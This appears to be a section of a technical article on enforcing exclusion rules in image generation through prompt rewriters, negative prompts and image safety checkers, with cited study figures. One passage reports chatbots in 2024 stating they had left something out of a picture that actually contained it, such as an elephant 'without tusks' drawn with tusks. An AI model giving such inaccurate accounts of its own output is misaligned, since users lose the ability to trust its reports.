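An operator who can't retrain the generator or change its sampler can still control the text that goes into it. Many services use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the generator, and the operator can give this model an exclusion rule in ordinary English. Google's image generator Imagen, for example, has a rewriting step that is on by default, according to Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt*. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes image generation as a built-in tool for conversations, so a developer can put the rule in the conversation's instructions.

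### Refuse, delete, replace or pass on

Suppose an agency is making advertisements for a garden furniture company. It tells the rewriter that the images must contain "no children, no alcohol, no logos". A designer then asks for "friends drinking beer at a rooftop party". The rewriter has four options for handling the alcohol alone.

| Option | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing |
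| Delete the forbidden part | "Friends at a rooftop party" |
| Replace it with something permitted | "Friends drinking orange juice at a rooftop party" |
| Pass the exclusion on | "Friends at a rooftop party with no alcohol" |

Refusing is safe, but it leaves the designer without a picture even though most of the request was fine. Deleting the beer keeps the word out of the prompt, but the generator may still add drinks because it associates them with "rooftop party", just as it associates bread with "bakery". Replacing the beer works better because it puts something else in people's hands.

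The last prompt repeats the rule correctly, but it leaves the generator to handle the negation, as with ChatGPT's elephant.

Even a small share of such prompts can cause most of the failures. Let q be the share of requests for which the rewriter passes the negation on, f_neg the generator's failure rate on those prompts, and f_pos its failure rate on the rest. The overall failure rate is

$$F=q\,f_{\text{neg}}+(1-q)\,f_{\text{pos}}$$

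As an invented example, if 10% of prompts contain the negation (q), and the system fails on 50% of those (f_neg) and 2% of the rest (f_pos), it fails 6.8% of the time overall. Nearly three quarters of these failures come from the prompts that contain the negation.

An operator who can see the rewritten prompts could use ordinary software to search them for words such as "no" and "without" and send back any that contain them for another attempt. But Google's rewriter for Imagen returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*.

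A rewriter can also name the unwanted thing without using a negating word. In *Why DALL-E Struggles with Negative Prompts?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes trying to make black-and-white colouring pages with Coloring Book Hero, a customised version of ChatGPT. The user asked for "A cute baby playing with toys", and the rewriter added "easy-to-color toys" and a closing remark that the scene was perfect for children "to color in". Some of the user's pictures included coloured pencils or markers. This is one person's experience, but it shows why searching for negating words wouldn't be enough.

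### A correct reply next to a wrong picture

In 2024, chatbots often wrote that they had left something out of a picture that in fact contained it. Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2024), in *Negation Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot for five images that each had to leave something out, and repeated each request five times. When they asked GPT-4 for an elephant with no tusks, it produced one with tusks and wrote, "Here is the image of an elephant without tusks, standing in its natural habitat."

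Nadeem and colleagues explain that the chatbot based its reply on the request and never looked at the finished picture. The language models had no such trouble with text alone. They were asked several times to describe the Earth without using the word "Earth" and succeeded every time.

In English, 19 of GPT-4's 25 images were wrong, as were 20 of Copilot's and 15 of Gemini's. The study doesn't record the prompts the generators received, so some of these errors could have happened even if the rewriter had deleted the forbidden word. An elephant without tusks is hard to generate whether or not the prompt mentions tusks, because so many pictures of elephants show them.

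When the request was for "a car with no dog on top", a dog appeared in the wrong place in 9 of the 15 English images. Hardly any generator would put a dog on a car unprompted, so the word "dog" must have reached the generators in most of these cases, probably with the "no" still attached. Requests for a room with no furniture or a mosque with no worshippers nearly always worked. A rewriter could easily have rephrased both as a request for an empty room.

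The samples are tiny and the systems are old. Huang and colleagues found that newer proprietary services draw excluded objects much less often. Prompt rewriting may be part of the reason.

### One list used in four ways

A direct comparison of rewriting with other methods comes from Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*. Their own method repeatedly adjusts the prompt's embedding and the random noise until a classifier rates the image as safe. To test it against alternatives, they used a single list of 20 unsafe subjects, from "hate" and "nudity" to "weapons" and "cruelty", in four places:

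- In the instructions for GPT-4o, which rewrote each prompt. The instructions defined an image as inappropriate if it contained anything on the list and asked GPT-4o to keep as much of the original meaning as possible.
- In the negative-prompt field of Stable Diffusion 1.5.
- In a question to LLaVA, which looked at the finished images and answered whether they contained anything that suggested the listed subjects.
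- In Unified Concept Editing, a method that changes the generator's weights to erase the listed subjects. Its images were so poor that the researchers didn't have LLaVA rate them.

The list names everything in positive words, so none of these uses requires a model to interpret "no weapons". The instructions for GPT-4o also included two sample rewrites, which replace the problematic content instead of negating it. In one, a girl with "crying spaghetti" in the style of Salvador Dalí becomes a girl with "dancing spaghetti".

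The test used the 331 prompts from I2P that were most likely to produce unsafe images. Peng and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score. The image classifier Q16 also rated the same images, without using the list.

| Use of the list | Unsafe according to LLaVA | Unsafe according to Q16, range over seven categories | CLIP score with the original prompt |
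|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 20% | 6–68% | 27.26 |
| Instructions for rewriting | 5% | 18–52% | 18.28 |
| Negative prompt | 6% | 0–33% | 25.58 |

Judged by LLaVA, rewriting and the negative prompt performed about the same. Q16 rated rewriting worse than the negative prompt in all seven categories. For self-harm, it flagged 34% of the images from rewritten prompts, compared with 6% when Stable Diffusion received the original prompts. There is no obvious reason for rewriting to make pictures of self-harm more common, so the increase may reflect how Q16 classifies images as much as how GPT-4o rewrites prompts. The evidence that rewriting works depends heavily on whether LLaVA or Q16 judges the images.

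Rewriting also lost much more of the user's request. Some drop in the CLIP score is expected, since many of the original prompts asked for unsafe content. But the negative prompt achieved nearly the same result with LLaVA while staying much closer to the request. A rewriter that replaces a whole prompt can easily change harmless parts.

All of these figures understate how often unsafe images would appear in ordinary use, because they count only the safest of ten images per prompt, and few services select images this way. When unprotected Stable Diffusion generated one image per prompt instead of ten, the share that Q16 flagged rose from 43% to 73%. Peng and colleagues also tested the negative prompt on 50 hostile prompts about violence, and LLaVA still flagged 36% of the images. They report no result for rewriting on that set.

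### Keeping copyrighted characters out

Rewriting and negative prompts can also work together. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested both on 50 characters, such as Mario, Batman and Elsa, in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*. An operator who wants to avoid legal trouble might write the rule "no copyrighted characters", and the obvious way to enforce it is to remove the characters' names from prompts.

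Leaving a character's name out of the prompt isn't enough, because a generator can produce the character from a description. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. With Playground v2.5, an open model, prompts containing only a character's name produced about 30 of the 50 characters, and 60-word descriptions without the name still produced about 24.

To imitate the rewriting step in OpenAI's service, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions that other people had extracted from DALL·E. GPT-4 turned "Mario" into a long description of a fictional character from "the world of classic video games", a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. The description omits the name, but almost anyone could recognize Mario from it, and the generator could still produce an image of him.

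They then added different negative prompts. The table gives the average number of characters that still appeared, out of 50, over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and two sets of five associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone removed about half of the characters, and the fullest negative prompt alone removed about a third. If the two had worked independently, using both would have left about 10 characters, but only about 4 remained. This is probably because the original prompt names the character, such as Mario, which counteracts the negative prompt, and rewriting reduces that effect.

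The phrase "copyrighted character" had no effect on its own. Copyright is a legal status that a picture doesn't show, so the generator is unlikely to connect the phrase with a red cap and a moustache. To name the right character in the negative prompt, the operator first has to work out which character a request suggests. He et al. assumed for their main test that a system could do this, although they also sketched two ways to build one.

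Their results also help explain why rewriting fails. They counted how many of the five words most often found alongside a character's name in LAION captions appeared in each rewritten prompt. Prompts that produced the character contained 0.67 of these words on average, and prompts that didn't contained 0.39. A good rewriter therefore has to change the details associated with the character as well as the name, perhaps by giving the plumber a green raincoat and removing his hat. To remove the hat, the rewriter would do better to write "curly grey hair" than "no hat".

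The combination also worked on three other open image generators, where it left at most 5 characters, but a video generator still produced about 11. The images kept the general traits the user wanted, such as "a cartoon mouse". Checking for those traits is a much looser test than the CLIP score Peng and colleagues used, which may be why rewriting seems to do so little harm here. GPT-4V identified the characters with 82.5% accuracy, which is clearly enough to establish the difference between 30 and 4 characters but not the one between 4 and 5.

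The generators in this test all date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones may recognise more or fewer characters, so operators would need new measurements before relying on these numbers.

### What Google and OpenAI advise

Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* advises users to "Describe what you want, not what you don't" and suggests replacing "no cars" with "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic". *Nano Banana image generation*, Google's guide to the image models built into Gemini, gives the same example and calls the technique a "semantic negative prompt". Despite the name, the user writes a positive description rather than filling in a negative-prompt field.

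Google's example doesn't quite follow the advice it illustrates, because "no signs of traffic" is another negation. "An empty street at dawn, with bare asphalt from kerb to kerb" would avoid the negation. Some sample prompts in the Nano Banana guide also contain exclusions, such as "No text" for a drawing of a dog.

For Imagen, which is no longer available through the Gemini API, Google recommended putting exclusions in a separate negative prompt field. Google Cloud warns that if the prompt is "a rainy city street at night with no people", the model may take "people" as something to include. It suggests cutting "with no people" from the prompt and entering "people" in the negative prompt.

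OpenAI's *Gpt-image-1.5 Prompting Guide*, by contrast, recommends stating exclusions explicitly, with examples such as "no watermark" and "no logos/trademarks". OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* also recommends stating exclusions, such as unwanted text or logos.

The examples seem to explain this better than a difference in ability between the models, since GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image both did well on Huang and colleagues' simple negations. An empty street is a scene that a user can describe, but a watermark is added on top of a scene, and "a picture without a watermark" has no natural positive description. Google's "No text" is the same kind of request.

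Someone writing a prompt, or instructions for a rewriter, can therefore follow both companies' advice by describing the scene in positive words and reserving explicit exclusions for unwanted additions such as text and watermarks. With an open generator that handles "no" badly, even those exclusions are risky, and a negative prompt or a later edit may work better.

Positive wording can also fail. The forum user with the colouring pages recommends asking for "clear, bold outlines" with the inside of each figure left blank, and not mentioning colour or shading. The user found that this helped but didn't work every time.

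### Rewriting the advertisement

For the furniture advertisement, a careful rewriter might turn the designer's request into this:

> Six friends in their fifties sit around a teak table on a roof terrace at sunset. Each holds a tall glass of orange juice with a paper straw. The plates and cushions are plain white, and everyone wears plain linen clothes.

The prompt never mentions children, alcohol or logos, but it addresses each of them. Giving everyone's age makes it unlikely that a child will appear in the group, but it also excludes people in their twenties, whom the agency would have been happy to show. Exclusion rules allow everything they don't forbid, but the rewriter has to choose specific details to describe. If it chooses the same ones every time, the whole campaign will show people in their fifties drinking orange juice, so the agency should ask for variety.

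The choice of drink matters too. "Alcohol-free beer" would technically satisfy the rule, but it looks like beer, and its name contains both "alcohol" and "beer". Orange juice in a tall glass is safer, although a viewer could still take it for a cocktail. Even if the prompt specifies what people are holding, the generator may still put a bottle of wine on the table.

Logos are the hardest of the three to exclude because they can appear on almost anything. The prompt describes the plates, cushions and clothes as plain, but the generator could still put a logo on a shoe, a parasol or a cool box. Describing every surface would make the prompt long and clumsy.

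"No logos" is also ambiguous. The agency probably means other companies' logos, since a furniture company presumably wants its own logo in its advertisement. If a designer adds the company's logo afterwards with editing software, the rewriter can treat the rule as covering every logo.

If the agency used Imagen, it could enforce parts of the rule outside the language model's instructions. The service has a setting that allows only adults in images, though Google Cloud lists "allow all", which includes minors, as the default for Imagen 4's generation models. On models that support a negative prompt, the agency could enter "beer, wine, logo" in that field. The service's safety categories include weapons, illicit drugs and violence but not alcohol or logos, so the agency would have to check the finished images for those itself.

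### Rules without a positive equivalent

A description enforces an exclusion only if every picture that fits the description also obeys the rule. If D is the set of pictures that fit the description and X is the set of forbidden pictures, the condition is

$$D\cap X=\varnothing$$

"An empty street" excludes cars without naming them, because a street with a car in it isn't empty. No such phrase exists for "nothing sexual". That rule permits pictures of mountains, kitchens and business meetings, and no single description covers everything it permits without also covering something sexual.

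The rewriter only has to find a description for one picture at a time, so most requests cause no difficulty. A request for a mountain needs no changes. Requests that come close to the forbidden content, such as a couple on their honeymoon or a swimwear advertisement, are harder. The rewriter can rule out nudity by dressing everyone in knee-length coats, but a pose or facial expression can still make the picture sexual. The rewriter would have to specify those too, along with the setting and any text in the image.

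Positive words such as "wholesome" or "family-friendly" are easy to add to a prompt, but they don't name anything specific that a camera can record. Their effect depends on what the generator associates with them, which may be children. A rewriter should be especially careful about introducing children into a request that is close to sexual content.

Some requests have no acceptable replacement. If a user asks for a sexual picture of a real person, changing it to a portrait in a knitted jumper produces something harmless but doesn't address what the user was trying to do, so a refusal is clearer. The rewriter's instructions should therefore say when to refuse instead of replacing the content.

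### Which part of the service enforces the rule

OpenAI has long divided this work between several components. In He and colleagues' test, when a request named a copyrighted character, a check on the request blocked it and DALL·E 3 showed a message about its content policy. DALL·E 3 still drew the same characters from some descriptions, because neither the check nor the rewriting caught everything that a description could suggest.

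ChatGPT Images 2.5 has checks before and after generation, and each can catch errors that the others miss. A check on the user's request can stop someone who openly asks for beer. But if the language model that rewrites the prompt adds a glass of wine to make a party scene more inviting, only the later checks could catch it.

The generator can also add a beer bottle to a party scene when the rewritten prompt doesn't mention alcohol, because it associates parties with beer. Checking the text can't detect the bottle, so the operator needs a model to check the image.

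## Exclusion rules given to a model that checks the image

An image checker doesn't generate images, so naming a weapon in its instructions can't put one in the picture. But it can still misinterpret a negation in its rules, just as a generator can. The two main kinds of checker are systems that use a CLIP-style encoder to compare the image with a stored list of forbidden concepts, and multimodal language models that receive the image together with a written policy.

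### Checkers built on CLIP

Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses a stored list. Boykis (2022) looked into how it works after it withheld a picture of dolphins. When the generator has finished, the checker computes the image's CLIP embedding and compares it with the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* uses cosine similarity for this. If v is the image's embedding, c_k the embedding of concept k and θ_k the threshold for that concept, the checker blocks the image when

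$$\cos(v,c_k)>\theta_k\quad\text{for at least one } k$$

According to *sd nsfw*, a copy of the Stable Diffusion v1-5 model card, the developers set a value for each concept by hand and kept the concepts secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

The concepts on such a list have to be positive, such as "nudity", because the software blocks whatever matches them. Suppose an operator instead described acceptable pictures as "no nudity" and allowed only images that closely matched that description. With affirmation bias, a nude might score 0.25 and a mountain lake 0.13, so the checker would allow the nude and block the lake. Even a perfect encoder couldn't match "no nudity" closely with every harmless picture.

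Putting "no nudity" on the list of forbidden concepts might work, but only because the encoder represents it much like "nudity". If the operator later switched to an encoder that handled negation properly, the checker could start blocking images that contain no nudity, such as a photo of a lake.

Positive labels don't make this kind of checker accurate. In a test described below, Stable Diffusion's checker caught only 26.4% of images that broke a set of 14 rules. Some of those rules cover things it probably wasn't designed to find, such as burning or decaying bodies. It also flagged too many harmless images for Schramowski and colleagues to use it to evaluate safety guidance, though they considered it suitable for warning users.

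A list of concepts with thresholds also can't express an exception. If "weapon" is on the list, a sword in an oil painting may score as high as a sword in a photograph. Treating them differently requires a checker that can interpret written rules.

### Negated questions about images

Multimodal language models can read such a rule, but they answer negated questions less accurately than positive ones. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each question has two possible answers, and the negation reverses which one is correct. Across the 20 models tested, accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 points. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, got 92.2% of the original questions right but only 72.7% of the negated ones. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of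 their mistakes came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

These scores allow a rough estimate of how often the best model took the "not" into account. If it had always ignored the word, it would have chosen the answer to the original question and scored only 7.8%. If it ignored the word only some of the time, and otherwise answered as accurately as on the original questions, its score of 72.7% implies that it took the "not" into account about 77% of the time.

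In some model families, accuracy on negated questions first fell with size and then recovered in the largest models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that ignores "not" gets more negated questions wrong as it gets better at the original ones. They also note that only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

In a task closer to checking images, Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight newer vision-language models whether each of the 600 human-labelled images from NegT2IBench fitted its prompt. For "a non-wooden bench", they asked "Is the bench wooden?" in one version of the test, where the correct answer is "no". In another, they asked whether the bench was non-wooden, where the correct answer is "yes". In both versions, an image passed only if the model answered every question about it correctly. In a third version, they asked a single question about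 the whole prompt.

The table shows agreement with human labels for five of the eight models, as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100.

| Model | One question about the whole prompt | Separate questions, negations kept | Separate questions, all positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 66.5 | 74.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 52.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 54.1 | 69.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
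| VQAScore | 33.6 | 48.6 | 49.9 |

Keeping the negations lowered all eight models' agreement with people, by 1.3 to 18.8 points. VQAScore lost the least, but even on positive questions it agreed with people much less than the best models did. Larger models also lost agreement, though Qwen3-VL-32B lost half as much as its 8-billion-parameter version.

Splitting the prompt into separate questions also helped, by an amount that depended on the model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, splitting added 18.3 points and removing the negations added another 7.8. For InternVL3.5-38B, splitting added only 4.2 points and removing the negations added 16.9. An operator who doesn't know which change would help a checker more should make both.

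These questions concern colours, materials and positions, and "non-wooden" is unusual wording for a question. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller for a rule about weapons.

### Policies written as prohibitions

Developers of image checkers often write their policies as prohibitions. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Google checker with default policies on sexual content, violence and dangerous activities. Each policy starts with "The image shall not contain", and the question "Does the image violate the above policy?" follows it in the prompt. Software converts the probabilities of the checker's two possible answers, yes and no, into a score, so operators can choose how strict to be.

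This wording contains a double negation. An image violates "shall not contain a weapon" if it is false that the image doesn't contain a weapon, which means that it contains one. The table shows three ways to ask about a picture of a sword and what happens if a model overlooks the "not".

| Question about the picture of a sword | Correct answer | Answer if the model overlooks "not" |
|---|---|---|
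| "Does the image show a weapon?" | Yes | Yes |
| "The image shall not show a weapon. Does it comply?" | No | Yes |
| "The image shall not show a weapon. Does it violate this rule?" | Yes | No |

Two mistakes can also cancel out. If a model overlooks the "not" and treats "violate this rule" as "match this description", it correctly answers "yes" for the sword. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model correctly interpreted the double negation.

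In practice, models usually don't reverse their answers when asked whether an image violates a rule. Zeng and colleagues gave the same prompt to Gemma 3, the general model they built ShieldGemma 2 on. It did far better than a model that regularly reversed the rule would. It caught 82% to 95% of the violations, depending on the policy, and 76% to 78% of the images it flagged were real violations.

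ShieldGemma 2 did better still on most of these measures, but its developers had trained it on this exact question. They also created the test images with their own data pipeline, which may favour it.

Checkers given the same violence policy can perform very differently. GPT-4o mini caught every violation, but only 40.2% of the images it flagged broke the rule. Since 32% of the test images were violations, it must have flagged about 70% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2 caught 90.4% of the violations and flagged about 10% of the harmless images.

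LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), another open checker, has a policy with nine categories, each with a list of prohibitions headed "Should not" and a list of permissions headed "Can". The weapons category forbids showing illegal weapons "with the intent to promote violence or harm", but allows weapons in a legal and safe context. For each image, the checker outputs a rating of "Safe" or "Unsafe", the category and an explanation.

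Helff and colleagues tested whether models follow policy changes by taking images that broke a rule and declaring that rule's category "non-violating", which made "Safe" the correct rating. The figures for exceptions rated correctly are calculated from the combined score they report. The last column shows how often a model normally rates an unsafe image "Safe" by mistake, which is roughly the result to expect if the exception had no effect.

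| Model | Unsafe images caught | Exceptions rated correctly | Expected if the exception had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 82% | 44% |
| Llava-OneVision-7B | 29% | 72% | 71% |
| ImageGuard | 83% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 1% | 100% | 99% |

The exception seems to have made almost no difference for the last three models. Llama Guard 3 Vision got every exception right because it rated nearly everything "Safe". ImageGuard kept applying its usual standard. The exception did change GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o also missed almost half of the unsafe images.

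LlavaGuard did well on both measures, and its training included many exceptions of this kind. Llava-OneVision-7B, the model it was built from, hardly responded to the exceptions. An operator therefore can't assume that adding an exception to a written policy will change what a checker blocks.

### Splitting rules into simple conditions

An operator can also break a complicated rule into questions that each ask about one visible thing. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 rules, most of which use "should not" or "not allowed". Its system, CLUE, uses existing multimodal models without further training.

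One rule forbids showing people or animals with visible, bloody injuries that seem likely to cause their imminent death. A language model turns it into these conditions:

$$(\text{people visible}\ \lor\ \text{animals visible})\ \land\ \text{bloody injuries}\ \land\ \text{death seems imminent}$$

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The checker answers a positive question about each condition, and ordinary software combines the answers. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o misjudged the full rule in all ten attempts but correctly judged one of its conditions.

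CLUE also rewrites vague rules before splitting them. In a rule about poses, replacing "in a suggestive way" with a specific angle between the legs raised accuracy from 74% to 98% on 100 images. The new rule is easier to apply but not quite equivalent, because a pose can be suggestive at any angle.

To save time, CLUE first uses CLIP to discard rules that are irrelevant to the image. This removes 67% of the rules and keeps 96.6% of those that the image breaks. CLIP receives the rules in their original, mostly negated wording, so affirmation bias probably helps. CLIP places "should not depict bodies on fire" close to pictures of burning bodies, which are the pictures that need checking against that rule. An encoder that handled the "not" correctly might discard the rule for those pictures.

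The checker's answers also need correcting, because a model may be biased towards "yes" or "no" whatever the image shows. CLUE runs each question with and without the image and compares the probabilities of "yes". If the probability is 0.20 without the image, for example, CLUE's settings count the condition as false when the probability with the image is below 0.14, and as true when it is above 0.84. For results in between, CLUE can cover the main object and check whether the probability drops sharply. If the result is still unclear, the model reasons through the question step by step.

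The researchers generated about 700 images that broke the rules and 700 that came close without breaking them. When the largest model, InternVL2-76B, received all the rules in one query, it caught 79.7% of the violations and classified 85.5% of the images correctly. With CLUE, it caught 95.9% and classified 94.8% correctly. Accuracy improved more for the small model Qwen2-VL-7B, from 68.0% to 86.3%.

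Splitting the rules accounts for only part of this. Without it, accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower on the two models the researchers tested. Without the correction for biased answers, accuracy on one of them fell from 87.4% to 66.6%. CLUE also takes 22 to 102 seconds per image on powerful processors, which may be too long for a service whose users are waiting.

The CLUE experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the "not", because splitting a rule also makes each question shorter and simpler. Zeng's and Helff's teams didn't compare negated and positive versions of the same policy either. A direct test would show a checker the same images twice, once with "The image shall not show a weapon. Does it violate this rule?" and once with "Does the image show a weapon?" Until someone runs that test on a particular checker, the NegT2IBench results are a good reason to prefer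 the positive question.

### "No weapons, except in historical paintings"

This rule contains a prohibition and an exception, but an operator can apply it with two positive questions:

1. Does the image show a weapon?
2. Is the image a historical painting?

Software then blocks the image if the first answer is "yes" and the second is "no". Writing W for "shows a weapon" and H for "is a historical painting", the condition for blocking is

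$$B=W\land\lnot H$$

The symbol ¬ means "not". The negation is still there, but ordinary software applies it, and software doesn't have affirmation bias.

| Image | Weapon? | Historical painting? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a man with a rifle | Yes | No | Block |
| Old painting of a cavalry battle | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Old painting of a fruit bowl | No | Yes | Allow |
| Photo of a kitchen table | No | No | Allow |

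To write the questions, the operator has to decide what the rule means. "Historical painting" could mean an old painting or a painting of a historical event. A newly generated image can't be an old painting, so for an image generator the second question might become "Does the image look like an oil painting of a scene from before 1900?"

The exception may also cover only part of the image. Suppose a photo shows a museum guard carrying a pistol next to a painting of a battle. The checker might answer "yes" to both questions, and the software would then allow the pistol. It would be safer to ask, "Does the image show a weapon outside a painting?" and to drop the second question if the rule only concerns paintings that appear within a larger picture. If whole images can also be paintings, the software needs both questions and a clear definition of each.

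Every extra question the checker must answer adds a chance of error. Suppose a rule blocks weapons except in historical paintings, and the checker recognises 95% of weapons but mistakes 4% of other pictures for historical paintings. If these errors are independent, it blocks 0.95 × 0.96, or 91.2%, of the images it should block. The operator can reduce the second error by applying the exception only when the checker is very confident, but the checker will then block some genuine paintings.

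### When the generator and the checker fail together

Checking finished images helps most when the checker catches what the generator gets wrong. Let V mean that an image breaks the rule and M that the checker misses the violation. The share of all images that break the rule and still reach the user is

$$P(V\land M)=P(V)\times P(M\mid V)$$

Here P(M | V) is the checker's miss rate on violations that this generator produces. Suppose a service generates 10,000 images and 200 of them (2%) show a forbidden weapon. If the checker misses 10% of those 200, 20 get through.

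The 10% usually comes from a separate test set, however, and the generator's own violations may be harder to spot. Suppose the checker misses 5% of obvious weapons and 55% of small or partly hidden ones. If 90% of the weapons in the test set are obvious, its measured miss rate is 10%. But if only 80 of the generator's 200 violations are obvious, the checker would miss about 70 of the 200, or 35%.

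| Relation between the errors | Violations that reach users |
|---|---|
| The generator's violations are as easy to spot as those in the test set | 20 |
| 80 are obvious and 120 are hard to spot | 70 |
| The checker misses everything the generator gets wrong | 200 |

In the middle case, improving the generator may help less than it seems to. If a better negative prompt removed all 80 obvious weapons, violations would fall by 40%, from 200 to 120. But the number reaching users would fall only from 70 to 66, because the checker was already catching nearly all the obvious ones.

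The generator and the checker are more likely to fail on the same image when they share a weakness. Stable Diffusion's checker is derived from CLIP, according to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, and the generator's text encoder is also part of CLIP. If CLIP doesn't associate an unusual weapon with the word "weapon", a negative prompt may not remove it and the checker may not recognise it.

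If a generator draws a sword because its prompt says "no swords", a checker that looks for swords has a good chance of finding it. But if the operator copies "no swords" into the checker's policy and asks whether the image complies, the checker can misread the negation too and approve the image.

A checker strict enough to catch most violations can also block many harmless images. In the example, 9,800 of the 10,000 images are harmless. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of them, about the rate for ShieldGemma 2 on violence, it blocks 980 harmless images. Even if it also catches 180 of the 200 violations, more than four fifths of the images it blocks are harmless.

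Before relying on a checker, an operator should have people label a sample of the generator's images, then measure how many of the images that break the rule the checker misses. The sample has to include images the checker let through, because the blocked images contain none of its misses.
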